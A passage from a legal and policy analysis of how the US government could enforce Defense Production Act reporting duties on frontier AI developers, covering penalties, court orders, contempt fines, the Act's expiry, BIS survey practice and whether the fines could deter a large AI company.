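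A count of chips or training operations involves no such opinion. BIS had also promised to keep the reports confidential. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to a regulator, partly because only the regulator would see them. But a promise of confidentiality is not always enough, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists even though the state had promised to keep them private. That decision rested on the freedom to associate, which a list of computing clusters hardly threatens. A company's best free speech argument would be against a question that made it state its opinion of how dangerous its model was.

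A company cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination to avoid reporting, because only individuals have that privilege. An executive could invoke it to refuse to give personal testimony. Section 705 once offered immunity to individuals who had to testify after claiming the privilege, but Congress repealed that provision in 1970, when it passed a general immunity law.

### If the Act expires

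Most of the DPA, including sections 705 and 706, is temporary. These provisions lapsed after September 30, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress revived them in November until January 30, 2026, and in December extended them to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, then moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026. The House cleared the bill by 370 votes to 48, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

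At the end of November, Congress had still not agreed on what would follow. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported talk of another stopgap lasting until February or March 2027. A stopgap would keep the Act in force only if it also changed the Act's expiry date. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. In June, Hill proposed attaching the same extension to a larger House bill (*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

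Even after the Act expires, section 706 lets prosecutors charge a company for offenses it committed earlier. Section 706 is itself temporary, so a defendant might argue that this power expires too. That argument would fail because a general federal law, 1 U.S.C. 109, preserves penalties under temporary statutes unless the statute provides otherwise.

Reports due after the Act expires are a harder problem. Section 705 gives the President power to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If the Act expired on December 11, 2026, the government could argue that it could keep demanding reports until December 11, 2028, because the two extra years would otherwise have no effect.

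A company would point to the expiry clause, which ends every section of Title VII, including 705, except sections 707, 708 and 721. It could also question how a new report could be necessary to administer an Act that had mostly expired. The most natural reading of the two provisions together is that the extra years let the government finish existing work, such as investigating old violations. It would be a strained reading to say they also let the government require quarterly AI reports for two more years, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

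If BIS's proposed rule had been in force, its calendar would have made a notice due on October 15, 2025, during the lapse. A company that skipped it could have argued that it had no duty to file that day. Congress could not have made the omission a crime by reviving the Act in November, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Prosecutors would have had a secure basis for a charge only if BIS had asked again once the Act was back in force and the company had refused.

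## Court orders and contempt

The government could also seek a missing report without prosecuting anyone, by asking a judge to order the company to file it. If the company disobeyed, the judge could fine it every day until it complied. The limits on criminal fines would not apply, and the government would not have to prove that the company acted willfully. This option is the best reply to the claim that the Act is too weak to enforce a reporting duty. The main problem is that a company could finish a training run before a judge imposed the first fine.

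### From an ignored survey to a court order

Under the survey regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), if a company does not answer a survey, BIS may issue a subpoena for the same information (15 CFR 702.5(a)). If the company refuses to obey the subpoena, the government may ask a federal district court to order it to submit the completed survey. When BIS explained the regulation in the Federal Register (2015), it added that the court can punish disobedience of its order as contempt.

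A subpoena under the Defense Production Act would be an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues on its own authority. Ignoring one is not contempt, because no judge has ordered compliance. Contempt becomes possible only after the government obtains a court order enforcing the subpoena.

The company could use the court hearing to argue that BIS had no right to the information. Judges review such demands fairly lightly. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court said a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the request is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A question about the size of a training run would easily meet the last two conditions. The argument would be about BIS's authority, and the company would raise the same objections to the reporting duty that it could raise in a criminal trial.

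The wording of section 705(a) could also limit what a court can order. In the U.S. Code, the section lets a court order someone to "appear and give testimony or to appear and produce documents". A completed survey does not exist until the company writes it, so the company could argue that it only has to hand over existing records. BIS assumes in its regulation that a court can order a company to complete the survey, but an agency cannot expand a court's powers by regulation. The government could work around this by demanding the training logs, chip purchase records and test results, and questioning an engineer under oath about anything missing from them.

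The 2024 proposal would have created another gap. Section 702.5(a) covers people who fail to answer a survey or other request they have received from BIS. The proposed AI rule required a company to send its first quarterly notice without waiting for a request, so a company that skipped the notice might have fallen outside section 702.5(a). BIS could have closed the gap by sending the company written questions, which would have added a few weeks.

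### Orders under section 706(a)

Section 706(a) is a more direct route because BIS would not have to issue a subpoena first. If the President judges that someone "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, the government may ask a court for an order stopping the violation or "enforcing compliance". If a company announced that it would not report, the government could go to court before the deadline passed. A judge could also order the company to write the report or admit inspectors, since section 706(a) does not restrict the order to testimony and documents.

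Section 706(b) gives courts jurisdiction over civil actions to enforce duties created by regulations under the Act. A company would therefore have a weak argument if it objected that it had broken only a BIS regulation and not a provision of the Act.

Once the government shows a violation, an order "shall be granted without bond". A bond is money that a party seeking an injunction often has to put up to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves to be a mistake. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that nearly identical words did not require a judge to grant an order, despite the word "shall".

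That case concerned wartime price controls. Officials checked seven of the 107 departments in a Washington store and found about 3,700 sales above the legal maximum, as well as more than 300 items without the required pricing records. The store had acted in good faith, setting up a price control office before the rules took effect and correcting the mistakes as soon as officials found them. The trial judge refused an injunction because it would not have improved compliance. The Supreme Court held that the judge had the power to refuse, and sent the case back for an appeals court to decide whether the refusal was reasonable. Judges had exercised discretion over injunctions for centuries, and the Court thought Congress would have spoken more plainly if it had meant to take that discretion away.

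Congress used the same wording in the DPA six years later. In *United States of America v. Walter Gerbron, Inc* (1952), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit applied *Hecht* to an injunction under the DPA. The company admitted it had broken the law but said it had begun complying before the final hearing. The court upheld the final injunction anyway, because whether to issue it was up to the trial judge.

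A judge with discretion to refuse an order would probably still grant one against an AI developer that had simply refused to report. In *Hecht*, the Supreme Court told judges to put the public interest ahead of the considerations in private lawsuits. The store's best argument in that case was its good faith, which such a developer would struggle to claim. In *Bowles v. Sacher*, a later price-control case, the court was especially strict with sellers who had not kept proper records, because officials could not show whether they had overcharged. An unreported training run leaves BIS in a similar position. A judge would be more likely to refuse an order if the company had filed its report by the time of the hearing and seemed likely to file the next one.

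### Why contempt fines can exceed $10,000

The maximum in section 705(c) does not apply to contempt, which is a separate violation, and section 705(a) sets no maximum fine for contempt. Civil contempt fines are meant to make a company obey rather than punish it, so a judge can set a higher fine for a richer company.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described a three-step procedure in *In re Sealed Case* (2023). The judge issues an order. If the company disobeys, the judge finds it in contempt and threatens a specific penalty unless it complies. If it still does not comply, the judge imposes the penalty. The government must prove the disobedience by "clear and convincing evidence", a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A company's good faith alone does not excuse its disobedience.

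The government's dispute with Yahoo shows how large the fines could become. In 2007 the government directed Yahoo to help it monitor foreign intelligence targets overseas, and Yahoo refused because it said this would violate its customers' constitutional rights. Court papers released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence show that on November 21, 2007, the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to compel Yahoo to comply, and that it won an order on April 25, 2008. Yahoo then asked to delay compliance while it appealed.

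In its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, the U.S. Department of Justice asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if Yahoo lost its request for a delay and did not begin complying within 24 hours. The court denied the request on May 9, and Yahoo filed a compliance report on May 14.

The proposed fine would have totaled $1.75 million after one week, about $26 million after four and nearly $7.2 billion after twelve. The NZ Herald put Yahoo's 2008 revenue at $7.2 billion.

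A judge today might not agree to let a daily fine double without limit. *In re Sealed Case* arose after Twitter was slow to hand over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. The trial judge threatened a fine starting at $50,000 a day and doubling daily. Twitter finished complying three days late and was fined $350,000. On appeal, Twitter pointed out that the fine would have exceeded the world's annual economic output in about a month. The D.C. Circuit upheld the fine, partly because Twitter had not objected to the formula earlier, but said that such a schedule would generally be improper without a cap on the daily amount.

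The court also listed more ordinary fines, including $50,000 a day against multibillion-dollar banks and $25,000 a day against the tobacco company Philip Morris. At a flat $50,000 a day, an AI company that defied an order for 100 days would owe $5 million, which is 25 times the effective maximum for one criminal count of failing to report but far below what the Yahoo formula would have produced. The size of the fine would therefore depend heavily on the judge.

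A judge can also jail a person until they obey an order. The Supreme Court held in *Wilson v. United States* (1911) that an order to a company binds the officers responsible for carrying it out. An executive who personally blocked a report could therefore in theory be jailed until the company sent it, though a judge would probably try fines first.

### When a contempt fine requires a jury

The Supreme Court limited contempt fines in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994). During a coal strike, a Virginia judge ordered a union to stop blocking entrances, threatening workers and damaging vehicles. The judge announced fines of $100,000 for each future violent breach and $20,000 for each nonviolent one, then held hearings without a jury and found more than 400 breaches. The fines totaled over $64 million, with about $52 million to go to the state and two counties.

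The Court held that the $52 million in fines was criminal punishment, so the union had a right to a jury trial. Once the union had broken a rule, it could do nothing to avoid the fine. Announcing the amounts in advance made no difference, because ordinary criminal laws also state their penalties in advance. The Court contrasted this with a daily fine for refusing to perform a specific act, which is civil because the person can stop it by obeying. (Obeying stops new fines but does not necessarily cancel those already due, which is why Twitter still had to pay.)

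Under *Bagwell*, a court can use civil contempt to fine a company daily until it obeys an order to file one overdue AI report. The government would run into trouble if it asked a judge to order compliance with all of BIS's reporting rules for years ahead, with a fixed $5 million fine for every missed deadline. That order would closely resemble the one against the union in *Bagwell*, especially since the Federal Register proposal had separate deadlines for notices, answers, corrections and clarifications. The government would be safer seeking a daily fine for each overdue item and returning to court if the company missed another.

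### A 100-day training run

Suppose BIS's proposed rule had taken effect and a company decided in February to begin a 100-day training run on April 15. Its notice would have been due the day the run began. (If it had planned the run by mid-January, it would have had to report it then.) The company sends nothing, and BIS, which is expecting a notice, realizes within a week that it is missing.

The intervals in this timeline are assumptions, and most of them are optimistic for the government.

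| Event | Subpoena first | Section 706(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts and the notice is due | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| BIS writes to the company, allowing 14 days | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| BIS issues a subpoena, allowing 14 days | Day 21 | Not needed |
| BIS refers the case to the Justice Department | Day 35 | Day 21 |
| The department applies to a court | Day 49 | Day 35 |
| A judge orders a report within seven days | Day 79 | Day 65 |
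| The company misses the court's deadline | Day 86 | Day 72 |
| The judge finds contempt and daily fines begin | Day 93 | Day 79 |
| The company reports | Day 98 | Day 84 |
| Training ends | Day 100 | Day 100 |

Even on this schedule, the government might learn little before training ended. If the order covered only the quarterly notice, BIS would then send its detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The answers could arrive as late as day 128 with a subpoena or day 114 without one. To avoid this delay, BIS would need to put the detailed questions in its first letter and ask the judge to enforce them too.

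A judge could act faster under section 706(a), which also allows temporary injunctions and restraining orders. But judges normally use these orders to keep matters as they are until they can decide a case. A company cannot take back a secret after reporting it, so a judge might want to hear its objections before ordering it to report.

The most doubtful assumption is that a judge would rule within 30 days of the application. In Yahoo's case, the order took 156 days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had a similar wait when it sought Elon Musk's testimony about his purchase of Twitter. According to the SEC (2023), Musk agreed to testify in September 2023, objected two days beforehand and did not appear. The SEC went to court on October 5. A magistrate judge took 128 days to order Musk to testify, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk's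 'baseless and harassing' claims against SEC swatted by judge* (2024). A district judge upheld the order in May, according to The Washington Times (2024).

If an AI case took as long to reach a court order as either of these, a subpoena would lead to one on day 177 or day 205, well after training had finished. The court found Twitter in contempt only 21 days after the warrant. But a search warrant is already a court order, so the government could skip the stages that would take BIS the longest.

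All of this also depends on BIS knowing that a report is missing. If the company had never filed one, BIS might not find out until months after training ended.

The company could keep training during the court proceedings, because section 706(a) lets a judge stop a violation, and the violation would be the failure to report, not the training. A late report would still be useful if the company had not released the model, because the government could ask about test results and the security of the weights. But it would be too late to ask for better protection during the training run.

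### Challenging the duty without paying a fine

A company that believed the demand was unlawful could make its case before any contempt fine began. Yahoo contested its directives for five months, and the Justice Department later stressed that it had sought penalties only after the company lost and still refused to comply. An AI developer could complete an entire training run in five months.

That protection largely ends once a judge issues an order. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, so the company has to persuade a court to delay it. Yahoo failed to do this and had to comply in May 2008, three months before it lost its appeal.

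### Past silence

A company could ignore BIS until a judge ordered it to report, then file on the last day the judge allowed and owe no contempt fine. It would have kept its training run secret for months at the cost of its legal fees.

In September 2024, Elon Musk skipped court-ordered testimony to the SEC to attend a rocket launch. He testified on October 3, almost a year after the SEC first went to court. He agreed to pay only $2,923, for the SEC lawyers' airfare (Nayak, 2024, *Musk ducks sanction for choosing rocket launch over SEC meeting*). The judge declined to sanction him further because his testimony had left no meaningful relief to grant (Reuters, 2024, *US judge rejects SEC bid to sanction Elon Musk*).

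Section 706(a) might allow one remedy for past conduct, an order to give up illegal profits. It lets a judge issue an injunction, a restraining order or an "other order". In *Porter v. Warner Holding Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the words "other order" in the wartime price law allowed judges to make violators give up such profits. But a company that failed to report would have little to give up beyond what it had saved on paperwork.

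To punish the failure to report itself, the government would have to prosecute under section 705(c), and it could seek a court order for the report at the same time. Its strongest charge would probably be defying the subpoena rather than missing the original deadline.

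## How often these powers have been used

The Commerce Department has required companies to answer surveys under section 705 since the mid-1980s, and there is no well-known case of the government prosecuting a company for refusing. Prosecutions may still have happened, since a misdemeanor case that ends in a guilty plea may leave no published opinion. Subpoenas can also go unnoticed, because a company that obeys one never appears in court. BIS did not give the number of subpoenas, referrals to the Justice Department or prosecutions when it described its survey program to Congress in 2024 and to the White House budget office in 2025.

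The government has brought criminal cases under other parts of the Act. In February 2026 it also threatened to use the Act against an AI developer, but neither the cases nor the threat involved a refusal to report.

### Criminal cases under other parts of the Act

Much of the early litigation under the Act concerned prices. The government froze most prices and wages in 1951 to control wartime inflation, and it took sellers who overcharged to court. Those cases rested on Title IV, which covered price and wage stabilization. The current table of contents of the U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) lists that title as repealed.

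Price officials could also use section 705 to inspect a seller's books, because the section covers information needed to enforce any part of the Act. A Korean War decision upholding such an inspection would help BIS defend a subpoena today, but it would be little guide to the punishment for ignoring an industry study. Congress did not mention industry studies in section 705 until 2003, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, after BIS and its predecessors had been running mandatory surveys for about 17 years. A company that refused a survey during those years could have argued that the Act did not cover such studies, which may have made prosecutors cautious.

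The 2020 cases came under Title I, which makes it a crime to hoard materials the President has designated as scarce, or to stockpile them for resale above the market price. In a March 2020 order published in the Federal Register, President Trump delegated the power to act against hoarding of COVID-19 medical supplies. About a month later, prosecutors charged a Long Island store owner with hoarding protective equipment and overcharging for it. In May, they charged a New York pharmacist over sales of N95 masks, and added felony charges of health care fraud and false statements.

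Prosecutors charged people with hoarding masks in 2020 even though hoarding has the same low stated maximum penalty as failing to report, so a low maximum does not by itself prevent charges. But hoarding masks is much easier to prove than failing to report an AI training run, because investigators can count the boxes and compare the seller's prices with the invoices. The public also wanted arrests in 2020. Any sentences in the mask cases would be a poor guide to sentencing in a reporting case, because a judge can measure a hoarder's profit, while a company that withholds a report may have gained almost nothing.

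### How BIS runs its surveys

Thea D. Rozman-Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, told a House subcommittee that the Commerce Department had carried out over 60 assessments and 150 surveys in 38 years, or about four surveys a year (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, 2024). The surveys vary greatly in size. BIS sent more than 9,000 to companies, universities, nonprofits and government agencies for a study of the space industry, and planned a second wave for the suppliers' own suppliers, according to SpaceNews. The survey of industrial 3D printing that began on November 16, 2026 covers roughly 500 manufacturers, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). An AI survey would be much smaller, since BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds.

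How many recipients answer is unclear. The budget office asks agencies for the response rate they achieved in earlier rounds of a survey, but in its *Supporting Statement* on survey methods, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied only that the number of participants varies from study to study. A 2025 BIS filing, also titled *Supporting Statement*, uses a response rate of 75% (21,000 answers to 28,000 forms), but BIS assumed that rate to estimate what surveys cost businesses.

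The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) gives 28,000 as the estimated number of respondents. In practice, this figure is an allowance that each survey partly uses up, so it isn't a count of forms either. In 2022 BIS had the full 28,000 left and expected to have 27,000 after surveying about 1,000 microelectronics organizations. If BIS sent 28,000 forms a year and received 21,000 answers, 7,000 recipients a year would be ignoring a legal duty, and the lack of well-known prosecutions would look much worse.

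A survey starts with a letter to the company and a link to an Excel form. In the later round of chip surveys, companies had 30 days to respond, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS encouraged them to submit unfinished answers as the deadline approached, and called it normal to return a response with required changes and a new deadline. Under the survey regulations, extensions are generally for no more than two weeks, but a company can ask for several. A company that stays in touch with BIS can therefore respond weeks after the original deadline without breaking any rule.

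The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also excuse a recipient entirely, for example one that has no presence in the United States or has been in business for less than a year. A well-funded AI startup in its first year could have asked to be excused, though BIS could have refused.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assigns compliance staff to every assessment. They work from detailed manuals, check each response and email the company if questions remain. For the microelectronics survey, the bureau's *Supporting Statement* includes $796,800 for "compliance support", nearly two-thirds of the government's estimated cost of $1.26 million and about $800 per recipient. BIS did not define the term, which presumably covers helping companies as well as pressing them to respond. It estimated that all the recipients together would spend less than that on their answers, $664,000 worth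 of staff time.

BIS has few permanent staff for this work. In its 2025 filing, it based its annual costs on four full-time employees, with at most three assessments under way at once. A staff that size could easily call 15 AI developers, though it could not pursue thousands of companies that failed to respond.

Private lawyers make the threat sound stronger than it is. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2022), of the law firm Holland & Knight, told chip companies that they had 60 days to answer the microelectronics survey and that failing to comply could bring "civil and criminal penalties". The only possible civil consequence was a subpoena followed by a court order. A manager who read that warning would probably have the survey filled in without checking how often the government prosecutes. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, BIS finished collecting the data in May 2023. That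 was about six months after the law firm's note, so either many answers were late or BIS sent the survey out in stages.

Companies also have reasons to answer besides avoiding punishment. Rozman-Kendler listed surveys that led to new government purchasing rules on counterfeit electronics and to working groups on the problems of uranium and titanium producers. The Pentagon says the results of the 3D-printing survey will help it shorten certification times and lower barriers for suppliers. The survey's announcement, as Newsroom America relayed it, stressed confidentiality and did not mention penalties. An AI developer has less to gain from telling the government how it guards its model weights, and may fear that its answers will lead to regulation.

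If recipients of the 3D-printing survey have 30 days to respond, as the chip companies did, the first answers will be due on December 16, 2026, five days after the Act is due to expire. Unless Congress extends the Act, BIS's power to enforce that deadline would depend on the disputed argument that section 705 outlasts the rest of the Act by two years.

### Why BIS put the penalties in its regulations

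For almost three decades, the penalties for ignoring a survey appeared in the statute but not in BIS's regulations. BIS added them in 2015 and said in the Federal Register that the rule would "facilitate compliance with surveys" and so produce "stronger and more complete assessments". This suggests BIS was receiving incomplete answers, although it gave no figures.

The proposed version of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), cited no company that had defied a survey. BIS explained that the rule would not require anyone to supply information beyond what they already had to provide. The rule also published the internal standards BIS had been using to grant extensions and exemptions, so it guided recipients as well as warning them.

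BIS received two comments on the rule. One called the Act arguably "outdated and unnecessary" and argued that the government could better spend its oversight money elsewhere. The other discussed corporate citizenship and insurance law, and BIS replied that that comment was unrelated to the rule. Neither mentioned the survey penalties, and BIS changed nothing in response.

Surprisingly, no trade association objected to a regulation under which its members' managers could be imprisoned. Businesses may have thought prosecution very unlikely or seen no point in contesting penalties that Congress had enacted in 1950. When BIS sought comments on renewing its survey program in 2025, it received only one, which it called "non-responsive".

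### The January 2024 survey of AI companies

In January 2024, BIS surveyed US developers about how they were building advanced models and what they were doing to keep them safe and secure, according to Rozman-Kendler. It also surveyed providers of computing clusters. In May 2024, Rozman-Kendler listed the survey among those BIS was still working on. BIS's 2025 filing lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys it had conducted since the program's last renewal.

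BIS does not appear to have said who received the survey, how many answered or whether anyone refused. It had good reason not to, since Section 705 makes the answers confidential and BIS normally publishes only totals. With so few recipients, even a total might reveal something about a particular company. BIS also typically takes 12 to 18 months to produce a final report, so one on AI would have been due around the time Trump revoked the reporting order in January 2025.

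The limited public evidence suggests that the industry expected to answer. The trade association SIIA (2024) mentioned the initial survey when it commented on the proposed reporting rule. It asked BIS to make the form easier by dropping questions that were not critical to national security and making companies' operation counts more consistent, since there are several ways to calculate them. The request for consistency also suggests that the totals companies gave in early 2024 may not have been comparable. But a trade association would be unlikely to publicize a member's refusal, and a company that objected to a question could have settled the matter with BIS privately.

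Even if every recipient answered in full, that would be weak evidence of how companies would respond to a permanent reporting duty. *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, called the exercise a "pilot survey", and BIS would have had little reason to be strict in a trial run. The companies also had less to hide than they would now, because few if any models in use had reached the reporting threshold.

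A company that wanted to resist could have cited Rozman-Kendler's testimony to Congress that the answers would inform safety and security standards for AI models and help to develop "guardrails". That testimony supports the objection that the reports were really preparation for regulation, although Rozman-Kendler also said the standards would help bring AI into technologies used for national defense.

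### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its models on those terms, and to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated its models as both essential to national security and a danger to it.

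Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon did not invoke the Act. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which Anthropic challenged in court in March.

The threat concerned Title I. It is unclear whether that title would let the Pentagon change the terms on which a company offers its software, and officials may have wanted to avoid a court case on that question. A reporting demand under section 705 would not raise the same question, so the Pentagon's choice is little evidence of whether the government would enforce a reporting duty. There is also little reason to think Anthropic would have refused to report. It objected to how the military might use its models, and in 2024 it had voluntarily agreed to let the government test them.

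The dispute is better evidence that a large AI company will defy a threat under the Act if it cares enough about the issue. It also suggests that officials consider the supply-chain designation more effective than the Act's fines, which are small. A designated company could lose its military business and some private customers. A future administration could try similar pressure on a company that withheld reports, but this would work only if the company had government business to lose, and a judge might question how a missing report affected the safety of the supply chain.

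### Empty threat or high compliance?

The lack of well-known prosecutions could mean that the threat is empty, because the Justice Department will not spend its time on such a minor offense, and companies know this and ignore surveys they dislike. It could also mean that nearly all companies answer, so there is nobody to prosecute. BIS's heavy spending on compliance support fits either explanation. Companies may need only help and reminders, or BIS may have to coax them because it cannot credibly threaten them.

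Evidence from a different survey suggests that a legal duty can work with very little enforcement. The law requires US households to answer the American Community Survey, but the government almost never prosecutes anyone for ignoring it. When the Census Bureau told some households in a 2003 test that answering was voluntary, the share who mailed back the form fell by more than 20 percentage points. However, a large AI company would certainly ask a lawyer about the real risk of prosecution, which a household is unlikely to do.

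BIS could settle much of the question for its own surveys by publishing what happened to each form it sent.

| What BIS's records might show | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nearly everyone answered after a letter or reminder | Prosecution was rarely necessary |
| Many answered only after a subpoena | The prospect of a court order matters more than the fine |
| Many never answered, and BIS did nothing more | The threat is empty |
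| BIS referred refusals, and prosecutors declined them | The threat is empty, even if most companies comply |

The records would need to distinguish companies that refused to answer from those that were exempt, had closed or were sent letters at the wrong address. A 75% response rate would be harmless if most of the companies that didn't respond had gone out of business, but alarming if they were large companies that had decided not to answer. BIS could also measure the penalty's effect directly by displaying it more prominently in half of its letters and comparing the response rates.

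The most useful figures for AI would cover large companies and sensitive questions. BIS surveys mostly ask about matters such as sales, staff, suppliers and equipment. A company that readily lists its suppliers might still withhold a test result showing that its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

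## Whether the penalty could deter a large AI company

There is no well-known prosecution to go by, so the best way to judge the penalty is to compare what a company would gain and lose by choosing not to report. The fine alone would deter very few companies that had something valuable to hide. Other consequences of defying the government might deter them, but most of those don't come from the Defense Production Act.

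### A company's calculation

Economists usually start from a model of lawbreaking that Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Applied to AI reporting, the model predicts that a company interested only in money will report if

g < p × (F + L)

- g is what the company gains by staying silent. It includes the cost of preparing the report, the value of keeping the information secret and the value of any delay that reporting would have caused.
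- p is the chance that the government catches and convicts the company.
- F is the fine.
- L is everything else that a conviction would cost, such as lost contracts, legal fees, a damaged reputation and whatever the company would pay to keep its executives out of prison.

Becker's model represents the punishment with a single figure. *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment*, a set of Amherst College course notes, defines it as the money value of the cost an offender pays when caught. Splitting that figure into F and L separates the fine, which Congress controls, from losses that depend mainly on customers, investors and officials.

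The model assumes that a company cares only about averages, so a 10% chance of a $200,000 fine deters it exactly as much as a certain fine of $20,000. A government that rarely catches offenders can make up for it by raising the fine. This is also cheaper than catching more offenders, which takes staff and time. The Amherst notes put the cost of a fine to society at about zero, because the money only changes hands. But a prosecutor enforcing section 705 can't raise the fine at will. A company's fine is capped at $200,000 per offense under the general sentencing law, or at $10,000 if a court accepts the maximum stated in section 705, unless prosecutors can prove a larger gain or loss.

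### The fine by itself

If L is zero, the company reports only when the chance of conviction is greater than g divided by F.

| Gain from silence | $10,000 fine | $200,000 fine | Fine of twice the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Cannot deter | Deters if p is above 50% | Deters if p is above 50% |
| $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Deters if p is above 50% |
| $10 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Deters if p is above 50% |

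A fine "cannot deter" a company that would profit from not reporting even if it were certain to be convicted. A $200,000 fine therefore cannot deter a company that would gain more than $200,000. Charging four missed quarterly reports separately would raise the limit to $800,000, which is still less than a gain of $1 million.

A fine of twice the gain avoids this problem because it grows with the gain. The company compares its gain, g, with the expected fine, p × 2g, and g cancels out, so only p, the chance of conviction, matters. But a court can count only the gain that prosecutors prove. If they prove half of it, the fine equals the true gain, and a company certain to be convicted would still break even by not reporting. If they prove less than half, the company would come out ahead even if conviction were certain. A company's private reasons for secrecy would be very hard to put a dollar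 value on in court, so prosecutors might well prove less than half.

A 50% chance of conviction is also a high estimate. Suppose BIS has a 90% chance of noticing a missing report, the Justice Department a 20% chance of then bringing charges, and a jury a 70% chance of convicting. Multiplying these gives p = 12.6%. The expected fine is then $25,200, or $1,260 if the limit is $10,000. Nobody has the data to estimate these three probabilities properly, but 20% is arguably high for an offense the government has hardly ever prosecuted.

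### Revenue and training costs

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (their current rate of income scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, the two companies together take in $200,000 in about 63 seconds and $10,000 in about three. Axios (2026) reported a higher estimate of about $120 billion, at which they would take in $200,000 in about 53 seconds.

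A fine would fall on one company, so Anthropic's accounts give a better comparison. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported revenue of $16,956 million for the three months to September 30, 2026, based on the company's filings to sell shares to the public. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum fine would equal 94 seconds of revenue. A year earlier, when quarterly revenue was $1,382 million, it would have equaled about 19 minutes. Relative to the company's revenue, the fine therefore fell to about a twelfth of its earlier size in one year, a much faster decline than inflation could have caused.

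Some developers belong to much larger businesses. According to Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $230 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would take in enough to cover the fine in about 14 seconds.

The fine is just as small compared with the cost of training. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs for models it released. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* put the cost of the most expensive single run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Spending has kept rising, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third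 quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Denain and Wu's method also gives a price for the smallest run that would have triggered the reporting duty, one of 10^26 operations. They divide the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. They assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in the main phase of training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. The run would then cost between about $120 million and $560 million on H100-generation chips, and less on newer ones. If it took 100 days, $200,000 would pay for about 50 minutes to four hours of it.

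The fine could still work, because even a rich company has no reason to pay a trivial fine if it gains nothing by staying silent. Revenue does not appear in the formula, but a larger company tends to have a larger g, the gain from staying silent. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a new model that added 1% to revenue would bring in about $1.8 million a day, so a five-day delay would cost about $9 million.

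### How much silence is worth

BIS's proposed rule would not have delayed training, because developers did not need permission to train. A company that failed to report would therefore have gained only by avoiding paperwork and keeping its information secret.

The paperwork costs an estimated $50,000 or so a year. If a company saved only that amount by not reporting, one $200,000 fine would deter it at any chance of conviction above 25%, and four such fines would deter it at any chance above 6.25%. A single $10,000 fine would not deter it even if conviction were certain. The true cost of reporting could be lower, because a careful developer already tracks its computing use and tests its models for dangerous abilities. It could also be higher, because BIS would have sent detailed follow-up questions and lawyers would have checked every answer.

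The value of keeping the information secret is harder to estimate. The Federal Register notice said submissions would be kept confidential, but the Act lets the President release one after finding that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. Officials could also leak a submission, or hackers could steal it from government systems. If a company put the chance of exposure at 1% and the damage at $100 million, not reporting would be worth $1 million to it, plus the savings on paperwork. If it put the damage at $1 billion, the $1 million would rise to $10 million.

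Some of the information could conceivably cause damage on that scale if it leaked. Denain and Wu point out that most research computing is spent finding out what works, and that a rival who learned the results could reproduce them for a fraction of the cost. But BIS did not ask for a training recipe. The total number of operations reveals little, and outsiders often estimate it anyway. Descriptions of how a company protects its model weights are more sensitive, because a thief could use them. Unreleased safety test results could embarrass a company or lead to a lawsuit.

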